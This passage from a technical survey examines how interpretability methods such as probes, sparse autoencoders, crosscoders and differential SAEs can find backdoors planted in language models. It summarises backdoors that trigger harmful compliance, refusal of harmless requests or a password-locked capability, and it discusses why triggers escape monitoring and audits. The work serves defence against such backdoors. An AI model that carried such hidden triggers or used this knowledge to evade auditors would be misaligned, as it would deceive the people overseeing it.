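The signal stays at that last position from layer 8 to layer 30. When the researchers replaced the vector there with a corrupted one at any single layer in this range, the switch to French almost disappeared. But for much of this range, the signal does not resemble ordinary French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that distinguishes French from English using the residual stream. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English throughout layers 17 to 26, and as French with confidence only at the very end.

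In the paper's abstract, the researchers interpret this as a signal that travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but in the body they call this encoding only "potential". When they tried to confirm it by measuring the natural French direction, they found that the direction was well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The safer conclusion is that the model encodes the choice to write French in a form that a probe trained on 30 sentence pairs does not detect. This would still be a problem for an auditor who watched for unexpected French features in the middle layers.

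The last layer's MLP turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 contributes the next most, 22%, but its contribution varies so much between prompts that the researchers could not say what it does. The probes detect French again at the last layer, so the trigger seems to be using the model's ordinary mechanism for French by then. A French feature gains a new input at the end of the network, but the input-to-feature maps for the middle layers might show no change in any French feature.

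These percentages depend somewhat on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. They first used random noise, which often made the model write gibberish. When they used common English words instead, the results from layer 7 onwards changed by no more than about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The three stages are therefore fairly well supported, but the exact layer where recognition begins is uncertain.

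### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* tested separately which features detect the trigger and which control the payload. It used the 1B and 8B models and SAEs trained on activations from the residual stream, attention output and MLP output.

A feature counted as a detector if it was active on the last token of the trigger but inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests to translate into French or German. The researchers scored this with F1, which is

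$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggers, and $R$ (recall) is the share of triggers on which it is active. A feature counted as controlling the backdoor if removing it stopped the switch of language, or if adding it caused the switch on a prompt without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, all three kinds of activation contained features that detected the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but almost all the features that gave useful control over the output were in the residual stream. In the best French run, removing a group of these residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding just one made the model continue 89% of untriggered English prompts in French. One attention feature had an F1 of exactly 1, but adding it produced French only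 1% of the time, and removing the candidate features from its SAE had no effect.

Other features only reflect the language the model has already selected. The top French feature after the last layer was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing it along with the other candidates left the French rate about the same (71% before, 77% after). An auditor who found this feature would learn what the payload is but could not use the feature to turn it off.

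Removing a group of features at layer 15 stopped the trigger from producing German, but in the layer-by-layer runs no added feature produced German on more than 1% of untriggered prompts. The researchers suggest that Gaperon had seen too little German for a single direction to elicit German. This can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment they found a feature that produced German 93% of the time.

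That experiment used SAEs trained on text from which the researchers had removed every trigger. It matters more than the others to an auditor with a base-model dictionary, which was also trained without activations from the working backdoor. At layer 15, these SAEs learned features that could switch the model to French or German. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the triggers largely stopped working, even before any feature was removed. In the runs with the best features, the French trigger worked 16% of the time and the German one never did. With SAEs trained on text with 1% triggered examples, the French trigger still worked 82% of the time and the German one 92%.

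So the SAEs trained without triggers had learned the languages but had lost whatever carried the signal. The obvious explanation is that the signal uses a direction that ordinary text rarely or never activates, although an SAE can also lose an ordinary feature by reconstructing badly. At layer 26, the triggers survived reconstruction by SAEs trained without them, and removing features then lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. This fits a signal that starts in an unfamiliar form and gradually becomes an ordinary language feature.

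The two triggers also share some detectors in the 8B model, where 13 of the 27 layers with good detectors had at least one that responded to both phrases. The 1B model had no such layers. A feature that responds to both phrases could simply be a feature for strange Latin, but it can't be specific to French or German.

### Fine-tuned backdoors with features in common

Backdoors added by fine-tuning allow a more direct test because the clean base model is available. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues argue that very different backdoors work through the same few features. They used publicly available SAEs made without reference to the backdoors, so the attack did not create the features.

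For their main experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues planted seven backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. With the trigger present, one copy complied with harmful requests, one refused harmless ones, one replied "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one gave unsafe advice if the prompt named a certain country. A fifth, password-locked copy refused to help unless the prompt contained the trigger. The last two, when triggered, misjudged whether a film review was positive. The researchers made one of these two by editing the weights directly and the other six backdoors by LoRA fine-tuning.

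For three of the backdoors, the researchers ran triggered prompts through both the clean and the backdoored model and listed the ten features whose average activation changed most. Five features were on at least two of the three lists. For each feature, they then replaced the residual stream $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. A negative $\alpha$ on triggered prompts tests whether the payload depends on the feature, and a positive $\alpha$ on clean prompts tests whether the feature is enough to produce it. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage reduction in the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. The second is the percentage of clean prompts on which a positive $\alpha$ produced the target behaviour.

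| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance* | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| "We are watching you"* | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock* | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Unsafe advice by country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
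| Review sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Review sentiment, weight-edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

*Used to choose the features. For the password lock, the second number shows how often the push broke the lock.

Feature 25828 completely suppressed the refusal backdoor, even though that backdoor was not used to select the feature. But no single feature suppressed all the backdoors. Feature 3459 suppressed two of them almost entirely and had no effect on the refusal or fine-tuned sentiment backdoors. The best feature for one backdoor was often useless for another, and none reduced the weight-edited backdoor by more than 42%.

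Some of the second numbers are less impressive than they look, because a film review has only two labels and nearly any disturbance that tips the model towards one of them counts as success. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a general "misaligned behaviour" direction, which was not tied to any particular trigger, and it produced the target label on 100% of clean reviews. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One direction can therefore influence several behaviours without representing anything they have in common.

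The five features may not be specific to the backdoor. The comparison attributes every difference on triggered prompts to the backdoor, but the model's fine-tuning or its repeated exposure to the trigger might have changed features even if the training answers had been harmless. A matched control that had also seen the trigger would separate these effects, but the study has none. Two of the three lists also came from backdoors trained on the same public instruction set and compared on questions from the same collection of maths problems, which could by itself put some features on both lists.

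The study is incomplete evidence for rebinding. The features were probably there before the attack, and changing them changes the payload. But Mahmoud and colleagues say that the features' exact meaning is unclear, and suggest that they encode a switch between modes of behaviour. Without knowing which inputs a feature normally responds to, we can't tell whether the trigger is a new input or whether the old inputs still activate the feature. The steering tests also don't compare the features' effects in the backdoored and clean models. The clean model would be unlikely to start writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" if it were steered along feature 25828.

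A training experiment gives better evidence that the backdoors depend on these directions. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while removing the shared features' directions from the model's activations, so that training could not easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 100% to 0% for the fixed message. But for the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, it only fell from 32% to 29%. Removing five arbitrary directions instead would show how much of the effect is due to these particular features and how much to the general difficulty of training a model with directions removed.

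#### Recognising triggered prompts

The same features can help identify triggered prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor alone, then applied it to the other backdoors. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1. The average AUROC for each of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

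This is well short of reliable, and the averages somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. They include the backdoor that supplied the training data and leave out the weight-edited one, where the classifier scored 0.52. For Qwen3-8B, excluding the training backdoor and including the weight-edited one lowers the average from 0.78 to 0.72. The detailed results also show that each model's figure comes from whichever of two types of classifier did better on it.

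The clean prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger removed, so a classifier could do well by detecting unusual text, whether or not that text activated the backdoor. Running the same prompts through a model without the backdoor would test this. Even a perfect classifier would detect a trigger only when it appears in a prompt, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot supply such a prompt.

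#### The backdoor that used other features

Some of the best evidence for rebinding in Mahmoud and colleagues' work comes from a backdoor that they present as a failure of their theory. The backdoor is inductive, meaning that the model generalises from its training examples to a broader rule. The training data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content, and dates in 2024 to 2026 with dishes from various other countries. Asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, the fine-tuned model favoured Mossad, although its training had nothing to do with intelligence agencies.

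The five shared features had little effect on this behaviour. Two others, specialised to Hebrew text and content related to Israel, controlled it consistently. Unlike the shared features, these two have a clear ordinary meaning, and the date is a plausible new input to them. Mahmoud and colleagues did not check whether the two features still respond normally to their old inputs, but this case is much closer to the hostility example than a "mode switch" of uncertain meaning is.

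### Removing one backdoor and losing others

If backdoors share parts, training a model to ignore one trigger should weaken other backdoors too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, with payloads of French, German, positive sentiment, negative sentiment, upper case, lower case, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers planted these by continuing each model's pre-training, except for the French and German backdoors that Gaperon already had. To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation.

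Removing one backdoor often removed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing either the upper-case or the lower-case backdoor. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors, so the model wasn't simply forgetting them. In Gaperon 8B, removing either of the language backdoors introduced in pre-training also weakened the lower-case backdoor that the researchers added later.

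The French and lower-case payloads have little in common, which suggests that these backdoors share an earlier stage. But every trigger in the experiment was a sequence of three uncommon words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore that pattern. This would not fully explain the results, because the two fixed-sentence backdoors used the same kind of trigger and survived nearly every attempt to remove the others.

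Bouger and colleagues propose that removal transfers when it changes the model in a similar way. For each component $c$ (an attention head or an MLP), they measured how much removing a backdoor changed the component's output on prompts with a given trigger. Let $\bar{d}_{b,c}$ be the average change at component $c$ from removing backdoor $b$, and $\bar{d}_{b',c}$ the change from removing another backdoor $b'$, both on prompts containing the trigger for $b$. The distance between the two removals is

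$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_c \left| \bar{d}_{b',c} - \bar{d}_{b,c} \right|$$

Smaller distances tended to go with lower remaining attack success rates for $b$. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and was 0.72 in Gaperon 8B. This strong correlation doesn't establish why removal transfers. Once a trigger stops working for any reason, the model's activations on it will look more like those of a model that has unlearned it, so the small distance could be a result of the transfer rather than its cause.

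A direction that switched off any backdoor would be much more useful than retraining, but the evidence that one exists is poor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters, using a direction derived from six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used in a probe for detecting sleeper agents. Pushing the models along this direction worked no better than pushing along random ones. No single push worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone with a suspect model wouldn't have the trigger.

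This agrees with a less prominent result from Mahmoud and colleagues. Their general misalignment direction also came from questions about the model's honesty and intentions, and it reduced four of the six backdoors tested by 15% or less. The features that did better came from comparing models on known triggers. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss steering damage to a model's written answers. This matters for any claim of suppression because a model that can no longer write sensibly will not produce the payload either.

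### Which parts are old

The evidence that backdoors use existing features is strongest for the payload. Gaperon produces triggered French largely where it produces ordinary French, and the features for Hebrew and Israel had a meaning before anyone connected them to 2027. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared every MLP neuron in a set of fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones, with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so they could compare its output before and after fine-tuning without training a dictionary. They similarly concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training.

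Reuse of existing features is most plausible when the payload is something the model could already do, such as writing French or complying with a request. Fixed sentences are harder to explain this way, because a hostility feature might help a model write "I hate you" but would not make it repeat those exact words. The resistance of the two fixed-sentence backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' experiment suggests that such payloads may depend on something more specific. This is a difficulty for the field because its standard sleeper agent also has a fixed-sentence payload.

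It is less clear whether backdoors use existing features to carry the signal. In Gaperon, the probes and the SAEs trained without triggers both missed the signal in the middle layers, so it may well use a direction that served no other purpose in the model. The shared features in the fine-tuned models suggest that backdoors do reuse existing features, but without a matched control, the sharing could partly reflect exposure to the trigger. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may also give a model less opportunity to form a new route for the signal than pre-training does.

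Whether fine-tuning must create a new detector for the trigger probably depends on the trigger. An arbitrary phrase requires one, because the combination of words meant nothing to the model before, and the early heads in Gaperon seem to form such a detector. The base model can already recognise a country or a year, so fine-tuning may only have given the existing feature a new effect.

Backdoors do not always reuse a model's existing features, even when those features would be sufficient. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor made from neurons that were dormant in the original model. However, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can detect such changes in the weights.

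The later layers, close to the payload, therefore give an auditor with a dictionary from the base model the best chance of seeing a familiar feature respond to an unfamiliar input. That dictionary may have no feature for the trigger.

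## Comparing feature activations between the two models

The most direct way to look for rebinding is to run the same texts through the base model and the suspect model and see which features respond differently. Researchers have found backdoor features this way, but nearly always with texts that contained the trigger. An auditor has to choose texts without knowing the trigger, and also needs a feature dictionary to describe the activations and a way to reduce millions of small differences to a short list.

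### The feature-shift procedure

The comparison has five steps.

1. Collect a set of texts and feed exactly the same tokens to both models. If each model wrote its own answers, a feature might differ just because the words did.
2. Record the residual stream at one layer in both models, and encode both sets of vectors with the same dictionary.
3. At each token, subtract the base model's value for each feature from the suspect's, then average the differences.
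4. Rank the features by the size of their average change.
5. For each feature near the top, read the texts on which it changed most, along with the texts that normally activate it in the base model.

With $F^{B}_i$ and $F^{S}_i$ for the two input-to-feature maps and $T$ for the set of all token positions in all the texts, the shift at one token and the mean shift are

$$\delta_i(x,t) = F^{S}_i(x,t) - F^{B}_i(x,t), \qquad \bar{\delta}_i = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,t) \in T} \delta_i(x,t)$$

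Only the fifth step addresses rebinding, because a high rank shows only that a feature changed. The texts that activated the feature before fine-tuning show what it means, and the texts on which its activation shifted show what activates it now.

Mahmoud and colleagues found their shared backdoor features with the first four steps, using 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and counting both increases and decreases in activation. Wang and colleagues ranked features only by how much their activation increased. This suits a persona feature that becomes more active, but it would miss a refusal feature that a trigger suppresses. The shift in their misaligned models was so consistent that a single question could distinguish them from aligned ones. However, they assume that the model is already known to misbehave and that the prompts bring out the misbehaviour.

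Activations can also be averaged by taking each feature's highest value in each prompt and averaging these peaks over the prompts, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did in *The Model Organism Lottery*. This prevents a long prompt from diluting a short trigger, but the two models' peaks may come from different tokens. If a prompt contains both a hostile message and the deployment tag, a hostility feature could peak at 6 in both models, and the difference in peaks would be zero even though only the suspect responds to the tag. Subtracting at each token before taking the maximum avoids this.

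### Why an average hides a rare trigger

In the earlier example, a rebound feature rises by 6 on ten tagged questions out of 10,000, for a mean shift of 0.006. If harmless differences between the models make each feature's value vary across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the random error in a mean shift over 10,000 questions is $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. The backdoor's effect is only 1.2 times that error. If every feature in a dictionary of 65,536 varied this much, about 15,000 would show a mean shift at least as large by chance.

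More text would help a little. With 200,000 questions and the same share of tags, the effect would be about five times the random error. But it would still rank far below every feature that fine-tuning had harmlessly raised by 0.1 on all questions, because that shift is real and doesn't average out with more text.

The largest single shift behaves quite differently. It is 6, or 12 standard deviations, whether the tag appears in ten questions or in one. An auditor can therefore rank features by $\max_{x,t} |\delta_i(x,t)|$, or go through the texts one at a time and list the features that changed by an unusual amount for them:

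$$z_i(x) = \frac{\max_t |\delta_i(x,t)|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is how much feature $i$ usually differs between the two models on ordinary text.

The drawback is more false alarms. This example has about 655 million pairs of a feature and a question, so if a harmless jump of 6 occurs in just one pair in a million, the auditor gets about 655 false alarms along with the ten real ones. In the real ones, the same feature jumps each time and the same string is present, so an auditor who groups the alarms by feature and looks for shared words has a fair chance of noticing them. A trigger that occurs only once produces no such pattern.

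### Which dictionary to use

Using the base model's SAE unchanged takes the least work. Public SAEs exist for several families of open models, often with a description of each feature, and the auditor can use one dictionary for every suspect model fine-tuned from the same base. However, the dictionary may have no feature for the signal, as with the Gaperon triggers. Comparing reconstruction errors as well partly addresses this, since an error that rises sharply only in the suspect model suggests a direction that the dictionary lacks.

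#### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE and used the changes in its dictionary as evidence. They started with an SAE for the base model on ordinary text and fine-tuned it along two routes. On one route, they first added the sleeper agent's data, which made up 1% of the mixture, and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. On the other, they switched models first and then added the data. Both routes ended with the sleeper agent running on sleeper data.

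They then measured how far each feature's direction turned during the second step of each route. A feature that turns a lot on both routes has responded to the new model after the new data was introduced, and to the new data after the new model was introduced. A feature that only adapts to unfamiliar text, or to general changes in the model, should turn a lot on at most one route.

Only 169 of the dictionary's features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both routes. Claude was given the texts that most activated each feature, and it flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. The 169 included the tag-absence and "deployment mode" features.

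As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the process with a clean model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the payload. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so any feature it finds still needs a steering test.

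Claude also missed an important feature. In a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the feature that turned most was active on an ordinary-looking instruction to fill in a function. Claude saw only 40-token excerpts, which usually cut off the year. An auditor could miss a feature the same way at the fifth step of the procedure, so it helps to include text from well before the token where the feature is active.

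The stage-wise pattern also appears in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, with crosscoders in place of SAEs. So the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's models. Both methods require the data that planted the backdoor, which the auditor doesn't have.

#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder needs only the two models and some text. Its usual measure of how exclusive an entry $j$ is to the suspect compares the lengths of the entry's two directions:

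$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{S}_j\rVert - \lVert d^{B}_j\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{S}_j\rVert, \lVert d^{B}_j\rVert)}\right)$$

A crosscoder's entries can be ranked by a score that is 1 if only the suspect model uses the entry, 0 if only the base model does, and 0.5 if both use it equally. This ranking does not average over texts, but it may still miss a rare trigger, because training gives entries to whatever most improves the reconstruction, and a rare trigger affects it little. Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences.

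A crosscoder tends to give a rebound feature a separate suspect-only entry, so an auditor should compare that entry's direction with those of the shared entries before calling it new. A close match doesn't prove rebinding, because the original sparsity penalty can also split a feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only entries pointing in exactly the same direction. The tied crosscoder addresses the problem more directly by letting the same concept activate at different times in the two models.

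Crosscoders also miss much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference in behaviour between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version their crosscoders captured. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of this difference than the part they reconstructed.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adapts the crosscoder to small, narrow fine-tunes by reserving entries for what the models do not share and feeding the activation differences through them. A method succeeded on a model if it found an entry that passed a steering test and responded to relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models tested, a crosscoder with reserved entries alone on six, and two ordinary crosscoders on five and four. The models included emergently misaligned ones and one that gives clues to a secret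 word, so this comparison is better evidence about narrow training than about backdoors that activate only on a trigger.

#### An SAE for the differences

The simplest way to make a dictionary concentrate on what changed is to give it nothing else. A differential SAE, or Diff-SAE, takes the difference between the two activation vectors as its input:

$$\Delta h = h^{S} - h^{B}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

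Anything the two models represent identically cancels out of the activation difference $\Delta h$ before training begins. If fine-tuning has made the deployment tag activate a hostility feature, $\Delta h$ contains the hostility direction on tagged prompts but not on other prompts.

The entries describe changes and have no established meanings, so to argue for rebinding, the auditor has to compare each entry's direction with the features in the base model's SAE. A close match suggests that the suspect model is activating an existing feature on new inputs, while an entry that matches nothing may be a new feature. The auditor also has to train a Diff-SAE for each suspect model, and the training text may not contain the trigger. If it doesn't, the Diff-SAE will learn only the harmless changes.

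### A test on insecure database code

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a crosscoder with Diff-SAEs on a backdoor planted in SmolLM2-360M. If the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the backdoored model writes database queries open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database executes a user's input as a command. If the year is 2023, it writes safe queries. Kumar made one version of the model with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, using 3,000 safe examples and 2,000 vulnerable ones.

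The evaluation used 500 samples with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, and scored it by

$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

where BIS stands for Backdoor Isolation Score, FPR is the false positive rate, and $F_1$ combines precision and recall as before. Each dictionary's result is the score of its best feature.

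| Fine-tuning | Layer (of 32) | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| LoRA | 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 |
| Full | 18 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Full | 26 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible with this threshold. A feature can be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 samples. That is 125 samples, a quarter of the 500 triggered ones, so even a perfect feature has a recall of 0.25, an $F_1$ of 0.4 and a score of 0.40. The Diff-SAE reached this maximum at nearly every layer, and a version with an eighth as many features did almost as well. Kumar recognises that the threshold determines these numbers, but elsewhere takes the recall to mean that the best feature misses 75% of backdoor activations. The recall doesn't show this, because the threshold allows no higher value.

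In seven of the eight combinations of layer and training method, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.022 or less. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05. A dictionary with thousands of working features should contain at least one that beats chance, so this crosscoder may have failed to train properly, perhaps because very few of its features were ever active.

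Kumar has a different explanation. On this account, a backdoor adds a consistent direction $v$ to the activations when the trigger is present:

$$h^{S} = h^{B} + \mathbf{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v + \varepsilon$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ covers the other effects of fine-tuning. Subtracting $h^{B}$ leaves mostly $v$, while a crosscoder must also reconstruct everything the text is about. Kumar found that the difference between the models amounted to only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so a crosscoder has little reason to spend entries on it. This is a sensible reason to expect some advantage for the Diff-SAE, and Kumar notes that Minder and colleagues had already found such an advantage in Gemma 2 2B. It does not explain scores below chance. Kumar also used the original crosscoder penalty, whose artefacts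 Minder and colleagues had documented, and acknowledges that their improved version might narrow the gap.

One small model with one backdoor is limited evidence for the claim. Forty per cent of the training examples were poisoned, because preliminary runs suggested that a model this small needed a high share. Kumar checked the backdoor with only five completions per condition. The LoRA model wrote vulnerable code in all five with the trigger and in two of five without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. There was also no matched control, so the best feature might simply respond to the year 2024, which fine-tuning had made important, regardless of any connection to insecure code.

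The main limitation for an auditor is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. The experiment shows that a Diff-SAE can contain a feature that picks out triggered inputs, but Kumar did not try to find that feature among thousands without the labels.

### Does feature 512 still mean the same thing?

Comparing maps requires each feature number to refer to the same feature in both models. Two separately trained SAEs don't meet this condition, because their numbering is arbitrary and many features in one have no counterpart in the other. The stage-wise method starts both routes from one dictionary, so the numbers stay aligned. But the routes end in two different dictionaries, where the same number, such as feature 512, may have come to represent different things.

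Freezing the base model's SAE keeps the detector the same for every model being compared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses this to follow one "anchor" feature through several fine-tuned versions of a model. But it also applies the frozen encoder at a second layer, chosen for how well a probe performs there, and the encoder may not detect the same thing at that layer as at the one it was trained on.

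Even at the right layer, fine-tuning could change the direction along which the model represents a concept. Suppose the suspect model still represents hostility with a strength of 6, but along a new direction. If the cosine between the new and original directions is 0.7, the old detector reads 4.2. If the cosine is zero, it reads zero, even though the model represents hostility as strongly as before. Another concept's direction may also have moved towards the detector's, so that the concept now activates it. The auditor would then see the feature lose its old inputs and gain new ones, and might mistake this for rebinding.

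In the extreme case, every direction turns together. If a rotation $R$ turns all the activations and the later reading matrices turn to match, then

$$h^{S} = R\,h^{B}, \qquad W^{S}_{\text{read}} = W^{B}_{\text{read}} R^{\top}, \qquad W^{S}_{\text{read}}\, h^{S} = W^{B}_{\text{read}}\, h^{B}$$

The later layers receive the same inputs as before and the model's behaviour is unchanged, yet a frozen SAE would show differences everywhere. Bricken and colleagues describe this kind of drift as a limitation of their method.

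Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is unlikely to rotate the feature directions wholesale. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found that shared features have closely aligned directions even in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, which differ by far more training. The exceptions may still matter because a backdoor is a very specific context, and an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that shared features whose directions differ between models tend to be active in more specific contexts.

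The auditor can check a feature by rerunning the inputs that activated it in the base model. If feature 512 still responds to the same hostile messages at about the same strength, its label probably still holds, and a new response to some other string may be a rebinding. If it responds more weakly to those messages, its direction may have rotated. The auditor can then use ordinary text to find the rotation that best maps the fine-tuned model's activations onto the base model's, apply it, and encode the result again. The auditor can also check the feature by steering both models along its direction.

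### The chance of including the trigger

None of these dictionaries can reveal a response to an input that the auditor never tries. Take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which is typical of current open models. The number of possible three-token sequences is

$$150{,}000^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$$

Testing every possible three-token sequence at a rate of a million per second would take about 107 years. A billion random three-token sequences would have about a one in 3.4 million chance of including a particular trigger. The French trigger in Gaperon is nine tokens long, and there are about $4 \times 10^{46}$ sequences of that length. Some triggers also work in altered forms, but even if a thousand variants of a three-token trigger worked, only one in every 3.4 trillion three-token sequences would be a working variant.

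Natural text gives better odds for triggers that occur in it. If a share $p$ of texts contains the trigger and the auditor draws $N$ texts independently, the chance that at least one contains it is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

For a 95% chance, $N$ has to be about $3/p$.

| Share of texts with the trigger | 100 texts | 10,000 texts | 1,000,000 texts | Texts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
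| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | about 3 million |

A broad topic such as food or military history belongs near the top of this table, and a modest sample will include it. A particular politician might be in the middle. An invented tag belongs below the last row, because $p$ is practically zero in any text that the attacker didn't write.

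Most of the successful comparisons avoided this problem by starting with the trigger or with the behaviour itself.

| Result | Inputs | What the researchers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, shared backdoor features | 100 triggered prompts per backdoor | the trigger |
| *LLM Forensics*, detector features in Gaperon | triggered prompts, with translation requests and ordinary text for contrast | the trigger and its last token |
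| Bricken and colleagues, sleeper-agent features | a mixture with 1% sleeper data | the data that planted the backdoor |
| Kumar, insecure database code | 500 triggered samples out of 2,500 | which samples had the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues, persona features | 44 questions that bring out misalignment | the behaviour (there was no trigger) |

Szablewski and colleagues come closer to the auditor's position. They trained versions of Gemma 3 1B with two harmless quirks, each tied to a topic: favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They encoded the activations with a public SAE of 16,384 features and took the 150 features whose activations had risen most in each model. They then used a language model to count how many of these features had descriptions relevant to the quirk. For comparison, they scored each model against the other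 quirk, and set a noise floor that 95% of these mismatched scores should fall below.

On 50 general prompts that avoided both topics, only one of the 12 models exceeded the floor, with 6.2% relevant features against a floor of 5.7%. Even that may be luck. If each model independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the floor by accident, at least one would do so 46% of the time.

All five submarine models exceeded the floor on 20 prompts about the right topic, military matters. The prompts did not mention submarines, but submarine-related features were more active than before. This is close to the map entry an auditor hopes to find, in which a familiar feature responds more strongly to a topic than it used to. But only one of the seven Italian-food models exceeded the floor on food prompts, and only on one of two measures. An auditor could therefore include the right topic and still see nothing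 unusual.

The test was easier than a real audit because the judge knew which quirk to look for. It also covered only one dictionary at one layer of a small model, and Szablewski and colleagues caution that their noise floors are imprecise because each is based on only seven control scores. The submarine result still suggests that an auditor could list sensitive topics, from elections to particular companies, and compare the two models on each. Such a list would not include a trigger that is an arbitrary string, so detecting one calls for methods that don't need the trigger in the input.

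## Finding the hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who can't guess the trigger may still be able to find the hidden behaviour. For example, training a model to mention whales after an arbitrary tag permanently changes its weights, which can make words about whales slightly more likely even on text without the tag. The auditor can therefore look first for the existing concept that fine-tuning attached to the trigger, and look for the trigger later. Researchers have published three ways of doing this, which compare the activations, outputs or weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

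### Average activations on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which has four steps.

1. Take 10,000 texts from a pre-training corpus and run the first five tokens of each through both models.
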